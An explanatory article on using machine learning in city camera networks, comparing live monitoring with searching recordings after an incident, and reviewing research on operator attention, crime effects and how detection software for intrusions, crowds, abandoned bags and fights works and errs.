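# Machine learning in city video surveillance: live monitoring and investigation after the event

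## The two jobs of a city camera network

Video surveillance, or closed-circuit television (CCTV), is the use of cameras whose pictures go to a restricted set of screens and recorders rather than to the public. Cities, police forces and transport companies point these cameras at streets, squares, station platforms and the grounds of large events. In a control centre, operators watch a selection of the pictures on screen while servers make recordings.

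A control centre uses its cameras for live monitoring and post-event investigation. Live monitoring means watching video as events happen so that someone can respond. Post-event investigation means searching recorded video for evidence of a known or suspected incident. Investigation is the older use. According to Idrees, Shah and Surette (2018), in *Enhancing camera surveillance using computer vision*, police first used surveillance to solve crimes, and deterrence became important once cameras were cheap and common.

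The number of cameras has grown much faster than the number of people watching them. The French national railway, SNCF, has about 70,000 cameras (20,000 in stations and 50,000 on trains) and a few dozen video operators, according to the Comité d'évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025), the official evaluation of detection software tried in France around the Paris Olympics. If "a few dozen" means 30 to 60, and they all worked at once, each would have roughly 1,200 to 2,300 cameras. The real ratio is worse because operators work in shifts. Town networks are far smaller. In the Scottish Government's *Public space CCTV*, the thirteen council respondents who gave a camera count reported between 20 and 524 cameras, and nine of them reported 80 or fewer. But even a small network can go unwatched, since some Scottish towns only record footage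 and have no local control centre.

The usual proposal for closing the gap is now machine learning, in which software derives its rules from examples instead of having a programmer write them. The software would have to do quite different things for each of the two jobs, as one incident shows.

### An assault that an operator sees

In an invented case, a man in a red jacket punches another man outside a closed pharmacy at 11.40 on a Saturday night, kicks him once while he is on the ground and walks off towards the station. The incident lasts forty seconds. The city has 400 cameras and two operators on the night shift.

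Each operator covers 200 cameras, too many to show at once at a useful size, so the operator watches twenty at a time, switching to the next twenty every twenty-five seconds. A full round takes 250 seconds, so the chance that any part of a forty-second assault appears on the screen is (25 + 40) / 250, or about one in four. Real operators switch less evenly. They spend longer on the bars at closing time, which improves the odds there and worsens them everywhere else. Even when the assault does appear, the operator may miss it, because it is one small picture among twenty and people's attention to uneventful video fades.

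Suppose the operator notices it anyway. Two men grappling under a street lamp may be fighting, or they may be friends saying goodnight. Idrees and colleagues use a similar pair, a murderous assault and a vigorous hug, to illustrate a distinction that people make quickly but software has to learn from data. In the next step, verification, the operator enlarges the picture, steers the camera and checks the neighbouring ones to decide whether the event is real and whether it needs a response.

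The operator then calls the police. In interviews for the Scottish Government in early 2023, council staff described sharing the pictures with the police control room, which uses them to decide how many officers and vans to send. When officers are busy with part of a group, the operator watches the rest and reports directly to the officers. In the invented case, the operator keeps a camera on the person in the red jacket and directs a patrol towards them, while an ambulance goes to the pharmacy.

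Live monitoring is worth doing only if someone reaches the scene in time. Seeing a crime early does seem to help. *Expansion of Police Surveillance Technology* (Piza, 2026) reports that in Newark, New Jersey, crimes in progress detected on camera led to enforcement at the scene in 33.1% of cases, compared with 17.0% for emergency calls from the public. The study found no significant difference for violent incidents such as the pharmacy assault.

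Detection software would be used at the noticing stage of this sequence. It analyses pictures from many cameras at once and sends the operator an alert that a particular camera may show a specified event. People still handle all the later stages. During the French trials, one team at the Paris transport operator RATP checked the alerts and passed only the plausible ones to the security command post, which decided whether to send anyone.

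### The same assault, found afterwards

Now suppose the pharmacy camera's feed was not on screen for those forty seconds. The victim goes to hospital, sleeps, and reports the assault on Sunday afternoon. The investigator starts with a place, a red jacket, and the victim's estimate that it happened between half past eleven and midnight.

The first task is to secure the footage before the system deletes it. RATP has more than 14,000 cameras and keeps their recordings for three days, or seven days for a group of 1,500 cameras, unless a judicial request requires longer. Under a three-day limit, footage of a Saturday-night assault would be deleted late on Tuesday night, so a victim who waited until Wednesday to report it would be too late. Police delays also reduce the time available. A Scottish officer complained to the Scottish Government's interviewers that in towns that only record, nobody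 could review a Saturday-night assault until Monday morning, or until Tuesday if Monday was a bank holiday. With a three-day limit, that delay would leave the investigator only Monday and Tuesday to secure the footage, or just Tuesday if Monday was a bank holiday.

Police can have trouble both getting footage and playing it. In some small Scottish towns the council stores the recordings, which limits police access to them. One officer described seizing footage and giving it to the crime office, which returned it because it could not play it.

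Next the investigator has to find the punch in the footage. If four cameras cover the approaches to the pharmacy, half an hour from each takes two hours to watch at normal speed, for an event of forty seconds. After finding the punch, the investigator follows the red jacket forwards to see where the man went, and backwards to find where he came from and perhaps a better view of his face. Every junction on the way adds cameras, and many of them belong to shops or housing blocks. Police in one Scottish town square relied on a shopping centre's cameras because trees blocked the public ones. The investigator assembles a timeline of clips from several systems, then exports it, documents it and gives it to the prosecutor. The footage is rarely the only evidence, and an officer in the Scottish interviews thought eyewitnesses were the best evidence and valued footage mainly for backing them up.

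The College of Policing's *Evaluation of object recognition software in policing* (2026), which outlines a study in three British forces, describes the usual way of viewing such footage as manual and labour-intensive. Investigators would use software at the finding and tracing stages. They would ask for people in red jackets near the pharmacy between 11.30 and midnight, and get back short clips to look through.

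Large operators assign the two jobs to partly separate staff. At RATP, desks in the security command post carry out video patrols and check alarms from the field, and a general duty desk uses live pictures to manage passenger flows. A different unit, the image-processing centre, answers judicial requests for recordings. But the security command post also has desks for recorded video. When someone finds an unattended object, staff use them to check how it got there, so that they can decide what to do in the next few minutes. Police Scotland (2024) consulted the public on software that would also combine the two jobs. It would look for objects by description, such as a red jacket, in both live and recorded pictures, so that officers could search while an incident was still in progress.

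In March 2008 the US military's research agency, DARPA, invited proposals for a system to do both jobs, called VIRAT (Video and Image Retrieval and Analysis Tool). The agency wanted an archive in which analysts could find, say, all the footage of three or more people standing in a group, and alerts during live operations, for instance when a person entered a building. The footage was mainly from drones, and analysts at the time searched it largely by fast-forwarding. But street cameras record the activities on DARPA's list (loitering, following someone, exchanging objects, getting into a car) every day.

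### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

To build a detector for assaults, developers give the software many short clips, each labeled as showing an assault or not. The software adjusts its internal settings until its output fits the labels as well as possible. It then gives each new clip a score, which developers often treat as the probability that the clip shows an assault. A person must choose a threshold, the score above which the software raises an alert or returns a search result.

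Suppose the punch outside the pharmacy scores 0.81, two friends hugging outside a bar score 0.74, and a man running for a bus scores 0.35. With the threshold at 0.70, the operator gets two alerts, and the hug is a false alert because the specified event did not occur. At 0.80, only the punch triggers an alert. At 0.90, there are no alerts, and the punch becomes a missed event. These results differ only because the threshold changed; the detector and its scores stayed the same.

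Two ratios describe how well a system performs over many clips. Recall is the share of real events that the software finds, and precision is the share of its alerts or results that are correct. If ten assaults happen in view of the cameras, and the software raises forty alerts of which eight show assaults, recall is 8/10, or 80%, and precision is 8/40, or 20%. The operator opens five alerts for every assault the software finds. Precision is fairly easy to measure, since operators check the alerts anyway. Measuring recall requires someone to review all the video and count the events the software missed, and the Comité d'évaluation found that the French operators seldom had the means to do that.

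Some alerts are correct but irrelevant. For example, a detector for people in closed areas will flag a maintenance worker on the tracks, whom the operator does not need to know about. The committee called these "operational" false positives, as distinct from technical ones. They take as long to check as mistaken alerts, and retraining the detector will not remove them because it is already detecting what its users specified.

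How much each kind of error matters depends on the job, and British testers once put numbers on the difference. The Home Office's *Imagery Library for Intelligent Detection Systems* (2011), a guide for companies that submitted software to government trials, provided for two roles. "Operational Alert" meant real-time detection for a human controller. "Event Recording" meant that the software triggered recordings for someone to analyse later, where, the guide explained, false alarms are a less significant problem. Testers combined recall (r) and precision (p) into a single mark:

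F = (1 + α) × r × p / (r + α × p)

The weight α sets how much recall counts towards the score. When α is zero, the score equals precision, and as α grows, the score approaches recall. For abandoned bags, the Home Office set α at 0.35 for live alerts and at 35 for recordings, a hundred times as high.

| Detector | Recall | Precision | Mark for live alerts | Mark for recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
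| Eager | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.85 |
| Cautious | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.41 |

The cautious detector is clearly the better choice for live use and clearly the worse one for recordings. The weights were officials' judgements about what users need, not measurements, and triggering a recording is a narrower task than searching a whole archive. The trial programme has also shut down, according to BRE Group's *CPNI Video Analytics Scheme*. The calculation still shows that calling a detector "good" is incomplete without specifying the job.

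### The two arguments for automation

People who favour live alerts are usually relying on a chain of five claims, though they seldom spell it out:

1. Operators miss events that their cameras show.
2. Software can recognise the events that matter.
3. The alerts are few enough for operators to check.
4. An alert leads to action while action can still help.
5. Operators judge well which alerts deserve a response.

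The first claim explains why a city might want help from software, but the software helps only if the other four also hold. Suppose that software finds 80% of street assaults, operators respond correctly to 90% of those alerts, and a patrol arrives in time in half of the remaining cases. A patrol then arrives in time for 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5, or 36%, of assaults, including some that an operator would have spotted without the software. A sceptic can therefore accept that the software is excellent and still doubt that it will change outcomes, because the city may have no patrol to send. The calculation also leaves out false alerts, such as a hug outside a bar mistaken for an assault, which take up time the operator could spend checking other cameras.

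The fifth claim matters legally as well as practically. French rules for the Olympic trials allowed software to detect eight kinds of event, including abandoned objects, weapons, crowd movements and people in prohibited areas. According to the French data protection authority, the CNIL, authorised staff had to check each alert before anyone acted on it, and nobody could face an individual decision or prosecution based on the software alone. If operators came to approve alerts out of habit, this check would no longer be a real safeguard.

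The argument for search is shorter:

1. Investigators know that an incident happened, and roughly where and when.
2. Some surviving footage shows it.
3. Software finds that footage faster than a person would.
4. Investigators check the results independently, against the video and against other evidence.

A weak detector does less damage in an investigation after the event than in live monitoring. An investigator searching two hours of video for a red jacket can discard thirty wrong matches in a few minutes, and can still watch the whole recording if the software finds nothing. The search also doesn't depend on a patrol being free to respond. But the recording won't help if the system has overwritten it or a tree blocked the lens, and software can't fix either problem. Estimates of the time saved should also include the time forces spend loading footage into the tool, which the College of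 Policing study set out to count along with the viewing time saved.

The fourth claim is the most open to doubt. An investigator whose search returns nothing may conclude that the man never came that way and stop looking. If the search returns a plausible figure in a red jacket, the investigator may interpret the rest of the evidence with that figure in mind. Investigators have more time to correct such errors than operators in a live control room, provided that someone checks the original footage.

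## What watching and recording achieve without automation

The case for live alerts starts with the claim that operators miss events on their screens. This is true, but the remedy depends on why they miss them. An operator with too many camera feeds needs fewer, and a tired operator needs a break. Neither change helps an operator who is wide awake and looking at the right feed but absorbed in something else on it.

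### Too many pictures

*See No Evil*, a review of the psychology of surveillance work by Hodgetts, Vachon and colleagues (2017), cites visits to control rooms where some operators faced up to fifty screens and others were responsible for up to 175 cameras each. In laboratory studies, performance already drops when people monitor four scenes at once. Wallace and colleagues tested how well observers could spot staged events for the Home Office in the 1990s. Observers detected 85% of the events with one monitor, 74% with four, 58% with six and 53% with nine. Switching cameras also makes the job harder, because the operator has to work out afresh what is happening in each new picture.

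Ergonomists have tried to set a limit on how many pictures an operator should watch at once. *Human Factors of CCTV* (Schreibers, Landman and Pikaar, 2012) reviewed about forty publications for a group of Dutch organisations that use cameras, and found that most of the literature put the maximum at 16. Field trials by Wood and Clarke suggested no more than nine where there is a lot of movement. In a related trial, ten traffic operators looked for objects on the hard shoulder of a motorway, and found them more reliably but somewhat more slowly when they checked one picture at a time than when they had four on the screen. By any of these figures, the operator near the pharmacy has too many, with twenty pictures showing and another 180 cameras off screen.

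The limits rest on thin evidence. As Schreibers and colleagues point out, many of the experiments leave out the screen size or viewing distance, and all of them used analogue equipment. The number of pictures may also be the wrong measure. In a 2017 experiment described by Hodgetts and colleagues, Stainer and colleagues found that more visual information made detection worse, whether it came from one scene or several. One camera on a crowded square could therefore be harder to watch than nine on empty car parks.

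### Looking at the event and not seeing it

Inattentional blindness is the failure to notice something plainly visible while attending to something else. Näsholm, Rohlfing and Sauer (2014), in *Pirate Stealth or Inattentional Blindness?*, tested it with a surveillance task. Their participants were 84 infantry soldiers who watched cameras as part of their duties and 87 civilians who had never done so. The researchers asked them to imagine guarding an outdoor site and to describe anything suspicious aloud to a colleague on the ground. The video showed an alley where four people pushed one another about, made what looked like a drug deal and stole a bicycle. About thirty seconds in, a woman walked into the background, put down a parcel, looked straight at the camera and left. Other participants were shown the same woman dressed as a pirate, with a parrot on her shoulder and no parcel. She was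 in view for nine seconds. When the researchers told twenty other people to look out for her, all of them saw her.

Of the 171 participants, 66% failed to report the woman in the video correctly afterwards. The failure rate was 55% when she left a parcel and 79% when she was dressed as a pirate, so people were better at noticing what fitted the job they had in mind. Soldiers did no better than civilians. Half the participants watched a clip of under two minutes and the rest watched nearly 43 minutes, mostly of an ordinary alley, but the difference between the two groups was not significant.

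Some of these results are less alarming than they seem. Many participants had noticed someone in the background but described her wrongly, in one case as a man with a saxophone. If any mention of a figure counts as detection, the share who missed her drops to 39% overall and to 24% for the parcel. An operator who half-notices a figure can also wind back or zoom in, which the participants could not do. The soldiers had limited experience, averaging 250 hours by the researchers' conservative estimate, which a full-time operator would pass in under two months.

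The result still matters for street cameras because an operator watching one event can miss another on the same screen, even when they are not tired. Näsholm and colleagues also describe an outdoor experiment in which people ran after a man and counted how often he touched his head. A staged fight took place beside the route, and 65% of runners missed it at night and 44% by day. An operator following a person in a red jacket towards the station is doing a similar task.

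### Rare events and fading attention

Serious incidents are rare in any one picture, and rarity makes people worse at finding things. Näsholm and colleagues report that Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed this with simulated luggage screening. People missed 7% of targets when half the bags contained one, 16% when one bag in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. This seems to be partly because people spend less time examining each image when they seldom find anything.

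Incidents can be far rarer than that on street cameras. On a British college campus, Smith found that round-the-clock monitoring of eleven cameras detected no incidents in three weeks, or about 5,500 hours of video. Extending Wolfe's curve that far would be rash, because a luggage image stays still until the screener decides, while a street scene keeps changing. But operators almost certainly miss a larger share of incidents when incidents are rarer.

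Attention also declines the longer someone watches. In the thesis *Optimal Characteristics of Inserted Graphic Objects in Stimulating CCTV Operator Vigilance*, Donald draws on some sixty years of experiments and puts the usual decline at between 20 and 35 minutes. Hodgetts and colleagues cite a task in which it appeared within 10 or 12 minutes. Researchers disagree about the cause. One theory is that sustained attention uses up a limited capacity. Another is that people could carry on but become less willing to, and save their effort for something more rewarding. If the second theory is right, a short interruption might restore performance, though interruptions also make operators lose track of what is on screen.

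Whether detection declines over time can depend on picture quality. Parasuraman and colleagues had people watch for someone reaching for or using a gun rather than a hairdryer, and detection fell over time only when the picture was degraded. This suggests that vigilance is less reliable on a dim street at night than in a well-lit ticket hall. Darker, Gale and Blechko (2008), in *CCTV as an automated sensor for firearms detection*, tested working operators on footage of concealed and unconcealed firearms. They concluded that operators can detect guns on camera but have a limited capacity for surveillance, and proposed software that copies the operators' most effective ways of searching.

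Airports use a different remedy, inserting images of weapons into the X-ray pictures of real bags. Screeners must report the weapons without knowing which are fake, which keeps them alert and makes targets less rare. Donald adapted the idea for cameras by inserting graphic objects into the video, and designed a test with a 90-minute video for novices and for operators from general and specialist surveillance backgrounds. Donald argues that a picture of behaviour linked to crime might prime an operator to spot the real thing, while an unrelated picture would probably just distract. Even with a well-chosen picture, an operator dealing with it is not watching the street.

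### Where the 20-minute claim comes from

People who sell or buy surveillance software often hear that operators miss most of what happens after about 20 minutes of watching. The likely source is a 1999 guide to security technology for American schools, which Mary Green of Sandia National Laboratories wrote and the US Justice Department's Office of Justice Programs published. Green wanted to discourage schools from paying staff to watch monitors. She described experiments that Sandia ran for the Department of Energy "20 years ago", in which people watched screens for several hours a day, and reported that after 20 minutes most people's attention had fallen "well below acceptable levels". The passage gives no sample size, detection rate or reference. It also doesn't define an acceptable level, and Sandia's standard may have been high because the laboratory works on nuclear weapons.

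A 2005 draft of the second edition of *The Appropriate and Effective Use of Security Technologies in U.S. Schools* changed the figure, stating that people become very poor at detecting suspicious events after 30 to 60 minutes. It cites three academic studies from 1961, 1964 and 1973 in place of the Sandia experiments.

*The Human Ceiling*, a white paper from the surveillance software company Ambient.ai, still repeats the 20-minute figure after the revision, and credits both the 1999 guide and a 1948 study by the psychologist Norman Mackworth. In Mackworth's experiment, people watched a pointer move round a blank dial for two hours and reported the occasional double jump. Their detection rate fell by roughly 10 to 15 percentage points after the first half hour. This decline is important in the history of psychology, but most people still caught most of the jumps.

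The claim has also become more extreme. Security Buyer's *Editor's view* states that operators fail to absorb over 90% of information after 20 minutes, and attributes this only to research "quoted extensively on the web". Another popular version is that they miss 45% of activity after 12 minutes and 95% after 22, which people usually trace to a 2002 article in an Australian trade magazine, *Security Oz*. None of the experiments described here found a decline nearly that large. The evidence supports the more modest claim that detection often starts to decline within the first half hour, by an amount that depends on the task and the picture.

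Advice on breaks is easier to defend because it relies only on the modest claim. Wood and Clarke recommended 20 minutes of watching followed by five minutes' rest. Shifts in the 13 control rooms that Keval and Sasse studied were very different, typically four 12-hour days, two days off and four 12-hour nights.

### What operators do on a shift

Field studies find that operators do many jobs that take their eyes off the screens, so the laboratory picture of a person who only watches is misleading. *Behind the Camera* (Baillie, 2019) describes a control centre in northern England where staff monitor 128 cameras in five towns and also handle alarms from elderly, disabled and vulnerable people. On quiet shifts, operators read newspapers and do crosswords. In one study, they said they needed frequent breaks to avoid "going wappy".

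Much camera work starts when someone else notices a problem. Police, shop staff or colleagues radio or phone with a description, and the operator tries to find the person and follow them. Researchers call this reactive surveillance. In proactive surveillance, operators search for trouble nobody has reported. Gill and colleagues found that operators with more than about 100 camera views tended to fall back on reactive work. *The Human Ceiling*, from Ambient.ai, describes the same pattern in a city where proactive surveillance fell by up to 47% as the number of cameras rose from 14 to 146. The company has an obvious interest in that conclusion, though it fits what Gill's team observed.

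Reactive work avoids several of the attention problems. The caller tells the operator what to look for and roughly where, so the target is no longer unexpected, and it is probably there. The school guide, which advises against live monitoring, makes a similar exception for watching the car park at noon if that is when thieves keep breaking into cars. In these cases, the camera adds a better view of an event that people have already found, or a way to follow a suspect who is walking away.

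Even then, the operator may not stay with the incident. Dubbeld observed a control room with 1,100 camera views, three operators by day and two at night. After calling the police about an incident, the operators switched to other cameras without waiting for officers to arrive, because they felt the rest had gone unwatched for too long. The Scottish operators described earlier, who kept reporting to officers on the ground, had far fewer cameras to watch.

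When operators search for trouble unprompted, they have to decide whom to watch, and some managers tell them little more than to "do surveillance". Operators rely on what has happened before in a place, on movement that looks too fast, too slow or aimless, and on prejudice. In the 1990s Norris and Armstrong spent nearly 600 hours in three British control rooms and found that about nine in ten of the people operators singled out were men, many of them teenagers. Operators chose more than a third of the people for no obvious reason. Smith found that hooded sweatshirts, baseball caps and puffer jackets drew attention. Choosing people this way is unfair to them, and it also makes operators miss incidents, because they aren't watching the other cameras while they watch a bored teenager. Hodgetts and colleagues expect overloaded operators to rely on such shortcuts even more.

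Operators often say they have a sixth sense for trouble, and there is some evidence of skill. In eye-tracking studies by Howard and colleagues, experienced operators looked at ambiguous events in more similar ways than untrained people did. The University of Bristol's *'Waiting strategy' helps street camera operators to judge suspicious events* reports that experienced operators may wait about two seconds before judging, perhaps to take in more of the scene. This similarity doesn't show that their judgments are accurate. Grant and Williams asked operators to predict from short clips whether a crime was about to happen, and The Psychologist reports that they did statistically no better than twelve untrained people, who scored 46.5%. The clips lacked the local knowledge operators normally have, such as who was fighting last Saturday, so the test may underestimate their skill.

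Baillie points out that nearly all the close observation of control rooms dates from 1990 to 2005. Pictures are much sharper now, but the human and organisational problems seem to have persisted. For *The role and impact of CCTV operators*, Papale (2023) interviewed 15 operators in Cape Town, whose complaints included broken equipment, power cuts, cable theft, too few staff, slow responses and poor relations with the national police.

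### Whether live monitoring reduces crime

Early evaluations of public cameras produced mixed results. Donald cites a 2008 review of 44 reports, mostly from Britain, in which crime fell after installation in 41% of the schemes, did not change significantly in 43% and rose in 16%. Such tallies give large, careful studies the same weight as small, poor ones, and before-and-after figures can reflect a general rise or fall in crime.

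*CCTV Surveillance for Crime Prevention* (Piza, Welsh and colleagues, 2019) pooled forty years of evaluations that compared areas with cameras to areas without. Crime fell by about 13% in the camera areas relative to the others. The largest reductions were in car parks, at about 37%, and the researchers found no significant effect on violent crime. This pattern makes sense if cameras work mainly by deterrence, because a car thief can choose another car park, while drunk people fighting outside a bar are unlikely to be thinking about cameras.

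The review also found larger effects in active schemes, where staff watch the cameras live, than in passive schemes, which mostly record. This is the best broad evidence that watching adds something to recording, but the comparison was not randomized. A council that pays people to watch may also pay for better street lighting and more patrols, and the review found that schemes combining cameras with several other measures did best.

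A randomised trial in Newark comes closer to isolating the effect of police responding to what camera operators see. *The Effects of Merging Proactive CCTV Monitoring with Directed Police Patrol* (Piza, Caplan and colleagues, 2015) compared camera areas that received extra monitoring and patrols with others that carried on as usual. One additional operator watched only the trial cameras, and two patrol cars responded only to what that operator saw. Normally a sighting would join the same queue as emergency calls. Over eleven weeks, violent crime and social disorder fell significantly in the treated areas compared with the control areas, but drug activity did not.

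Live monitoring can therefore affect violence, which the pooled evidence on ordinary schemes does not suggest. But the trial combined monitoring with police cars that visited the same few streets for eleven weeks, and the cars might have reduced crime without an operator. The combination was also expensive, and a city that buys detection software without the cars is buying something the trial did not test.

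Many American police departments now run real-time crime centres, where staff combine live cameras with number-plate readers, gunshot sensors and police databases, and pass what they find to officers on their way to a call. *Does the Rapid Deployment of Information to Police Improve Crime Solvability?* (Guerette and Przeszlowski, 2023) found that the odds of clearing a violent crime in Miami were about two-thirds higher when the centre had helped. In American usage, police clear a case when they make an arrest or close it for a reason such as the suspect's death. *Do Real-Time Crime Centers Improve Case Clearance?* (Arietti, 2024) found that clearance rates rose in Chicago districts that got a centre, more for property crime than for violent crime.

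I would trust the Chicago comparison somewhat more.

In Miami, the staff partly chose which cases they helped with, and cases with a camera nearby or a number plate to search for were already easier to clear. Comparing whole districts before and after avoids that problem. Neither study shows how much of the gain came from the cameras rather than the plate readers or the databases.

### What recordings add to an investigation

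The fullest account of how investigators use recordings comes from the railways. Ashby (2017), in *The Value of CCTV Surveillance Cameras as an Investigative Tool*, analysed 251,195 crimes that the British Transport Police recorded between 2011 and 2015. Investigators had footage in 45% of all cases and judged it useful in 29% of all cases, or about two-thirds of those with footage.

Investigators were more likely to have footage of serious offences, and less likely to have it when nobody knew what time the offence took place. Police solved more of the cases with useful footage for every type of crime except fraud and the possession of drugs or weapons. Possession is an exception because police usually discover it by searching someone, so they already have a suspect. Railways have many cameras and one specialist police force that knows whom to ask for the recordings, so rates for ordinary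 streets could well be lower.

In murder cases, where police put in far more effort, the figures are higher. Hodgetts and colleagues cite a Scotland Yard review of 90 murder investigations in one year. Detectives used footage in 86 and considered it key to solving 65.

None of these figures measures how many crimes police solved because of a camera. "Useful" is an investigator's judgement, and footage can be useful by ruling out a suspect, fixing a time or backing up a witness, without changing the result. Officers may remember footage as more useful once a case has ended well. Cases with footage also tend to differ from cases without it. If police solve 40 of every 100 robberies with useful footage and 20 of every 100 without, footage appears to account for 20 of the 40 solved. But victims in the robberies with footage tend to have reported quickly and known the time and place, so police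 might have solved 30 of every 100 such robberies anyway. Footage would then account for only 10.

*The Effect of Public Surveillance Cameras on Crime Clearance Rates* (Jung and Wheeler, 2023) avoided much of this problem by studying places instead of cases with footage. It compared clearance rates at different distances from public cameras in Dallas, before and after installation. Clearance rose close to the cameras, but the effect faded with distance and came mainly from thefts. This benefit is much smaller than one might expect from the British figures, but the studies measure different things. Dallas detectives could already get recordings from shops and homes, so the comparison shows what an extra public camera adds, not what detectives would lose if all footage disappeared. *Does CCTV Help Police Solve Crime?* (Morgan and Dowling, 2019) found that police were more likely to solve crimes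 on Sydney's railways when they requested and received footage. This agrees with Ashby but has the same difficulty, since those cases may differ from the others in ways that affect whether they are solved.

### Why footage is missing or too poor to use

Footage of an incident may be missing because the system has already deleted it, no camera covered the spot, or the camera was broken. Even when the recording survives, it takes longer to search if the time of the incident is uncertain. If someone leaves a bicycle at a station at eight in the morning and finds it gone at six in the evening, the investigator has ten hours of footage to search, and the police may reasonably decide not to do so for a cheap bicycle.

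The most common problem with surviving footage is that the person is too small in it. Schreibers and colleagues reproduce a guideline based on how much of the picture's height a person fills. At 10%, a viewer can be fairly certain that someone is there. Recognising a person the viewer already knows requires 50%. Establishing a stranger's identity beyond reasonable doubt requires 120%, which means the whole body doesn't fit in the frame. Sharper cameras lower these percentages, but the face must still cover enough pixels.

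Live monitoring and investigation after the event need different camera views. A camera with a view wide enough to show an operator a fight anywhere outside the pharmacy will probably show the attacker too small to identify, while one close enough to capture faces at the door will miss a fight ten metres away. A camera that an operator can steer and zoom can serve both purposes, provided that someone is steering it. If it sweeps back and forth automatically instead, it is more likely to be facing the wrong way when something happens, as the 1999 school guide warns.

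Settings that save storage and transmission capacity also degrade the footage. Compression can remove small details. A guideline from the American public transport industry accepts four or five frames a second in quiet pedestrian areas. At that rate, the gap between frames is about a fifth to a quarter of a second, long enough to miss the moment when a punch lands or an object changes hands.

Poor footage can still be useful. Both editions of the school guide say that pupils who see themselves on a recording usually admit what they did, even when the picture is too poor to identify them in court. This claim is based on what schools reported, and an adult suspect with a lawyer may be less likely to confess.

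Someone has to watch the recording, and reviewers can miss things just as live operators do. Hillstrom, Hope and Nee (2008) advise training reviewers on degraded images as well as clear ones, and giving them practice in which they can miss a target and then learn that they missed it.

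## How software detects events in live video

Software can process video from every camera in a city at once, and its performance doesn't drop after half an hour. But it also makes mistakes, which depend on the method it uses. Some systems find people and objects and apply rules to their positions. Others learn from labelled clips to recognise actions such as a punch or a fall. Anomaly detection systems learn what normal video looks like and give high scores to video that differs from it. A system that reliably detects someone on a railway track may therefore be poor at detecting a fight.

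### Rules about people and objects

Rule-based systems usually start with object detection. A neural network, a program that learns from examples, takes a single frame and returns a set of boxes, each with a score and a label such as "person" or "bag". Dumitru and Spînu (2026), in *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance*, trained such a network to find weapons. They included pictures of phones, wallets and bank cards so that it would learn not to confuse these with weapons. On about 2,200 test images, it found 90% of the weapons, and 94% of its detections were correct. The test images came from the same two collections as the training images, so a knife in a dim street could be much harder to find.

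The detector treats each frame separately, so the software also has to work out which boxes show the same person over time. A common method forms a track by linking the boxes that overlap most from one frame to the next. Tracks break easily. For example, someone who walks behind a kiosk may get a new number when they come out, which restarts any timer attached to the old one.

Once software can track people, it can detect intrusion with a simple rule. Someone draws a zone on the camera's picture, and the software raises an alert if a person enters it and stays for, say, two seconds. The rule suits railways because fences can keep people off open track but don't work in stations, as Zhang, Aftab and colleagues point out in *Recent Advances in Video Analytics for Rail Network Surveillance* (2022).

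Suppose a camera looks across a platform towards the track. In the picture, the platform edge runs along row 400, counting pixels down from the top, and the track lies above that row. A woman is standing on the platform with her feet at row 430. Her head and shoulders overlap the track in the picture, so a rule that tested the whole box the software draws around her would wrongly place her on the track. A better rule tests only the bottom of the box, where her feet should be. But if a luggage trolley hides her legs, the box may end at her waist, at row 370, and the software will place her on the track even though she hasn't moved.

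Under a crowd density rule, the software counts the people in a zone and divides by the zone's area. If the zone covers 60 square metres and the limit is three people per square metre, the software should raise an alert at 180 people. The software needs the area on the ground, because a patch at the top of the picture may cover several times as much ground as a patch of the same size at the bottom. People also block the camera's view of one another, so the count gets less accurate as the crowd thickens, which is when it matters most. Xu, Fookes and Sridharan (2018), in *Automatic Event Detection for Signal-based Surveillance*, explain that this blocking is a particular problem indoors, where the ceiling limits camera height. If the software can find only 120 of the 180 people, it calculates two per square metre and raises no alert.

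Someone has to set the zones and limits for each camera. At first in the French Olympic trials, SNCF spent nearly two weeks on this setup before events that lasted one to three days. The settings stop working when an operator steers or zooms the camera, because the zone then covers different ground.

An abandoned bag involves two rules. The object must stay still for a set time, usually 30 or 60 seconds, and its owner must be too far away, often more than three metres or three times the object's width. These are the usual definitions in Luna, San Miguel and colleagues' *Abandoned Object Detection in Video-Surveillance* (2018), a survey that also compares the methods by experiment. Many of the systems it covers keep a picture of the empty scene and compare each new frame with it. Every pixel has a timer, F, which changes with each frame:

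F(new) = F(old) + α, if the pixel differs from the empty scene

F(new) = F(old) − β, if the pixel matches the empty scene

When F gets close to 1, the software treats the pixel as part of a stationary object. At ten frames a second and with a limit of 60 seconds, α, the amount F rises per frame, is 1/600. Developers make β, the amount F falls per frame when the pixel matches the background, larger so that F resets soon after someone picks up the bag. If β is 1/20, two seconds of matching frames cancel a whole minute. A large β can therefore make the software miss a bag against a grey wall when people in grey coats walk in front of it, because the software mistakes the coats for the wall.

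The software also has to update its picture of the empty scene as shadows move and lights come on. If it updates the picture too slowly, it treats a new shadow as an object, and if it updates too quickly, the bag becomes part of the empty scene before the timer expires. Luna and colleagues found that older, simpler update methods worked about as well for this task as newer ones that do better in general tests, and needed much less computing.

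The timer responds to anything that has stopped moving. In an example from *Real-Time Deep Learning Method for Abandoned Luggage Detection in Video* (2018), it picked out a suitcase, two people standing still and an underground train, so a second stage had to identify the luggage.

Deciding whether a bag has an owner nearby is harder. *CNNs for Surveillance Footage Scene Classification* (2018) describes a bag that software failed to report because a person partly blocked the view of it. The person was well away from the bag, but a single camera doesn't measure depth, so the two appeared close together. The software also missed bags next to other stationary objects, which is a serious weakness on a platform with benches and bins. The opposite error happens when a pillar hides an owner who is standing beside the bag.

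A rule that raises an alert when nobody is within three metres of a bag may never do so on a busy platform, because somebody is nearly always that close. *VERSA* (O'Hara, 2008), a thesis on writing rules for surveillance video, links the bag to one person instead. The software looks for a frame with a person but no object, a later frame with the same person near an object, and a still later frame in which they are far apart. This worked on a recording of someone leaving a bag in a lobby, but O'Hara used tracks that people had marked by hand. Automatic tracking would have to follow the owner through the crowd without losing them.

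Despite these problems, rules let operators understand why an alert occurred and change a timer without retraining anything. The rules themselves also require no recordings of past incidents.

### Recognising actions

Software can't tell a fight from a hug by people's positions alone, since they stand close together in both. Action recognition therefore uses short clips. Dumitru and Spînu's system takes two seconds of video at a time. One part of its network processes 8 frames, mainly to recognise what is in the scene, while another processes 32 frames to pick up fast movement. The network gives the clip separate scores for normal activity, fighting and vandalism, and the software raises an alert if the score for fighting or vandalism is above 0.5.

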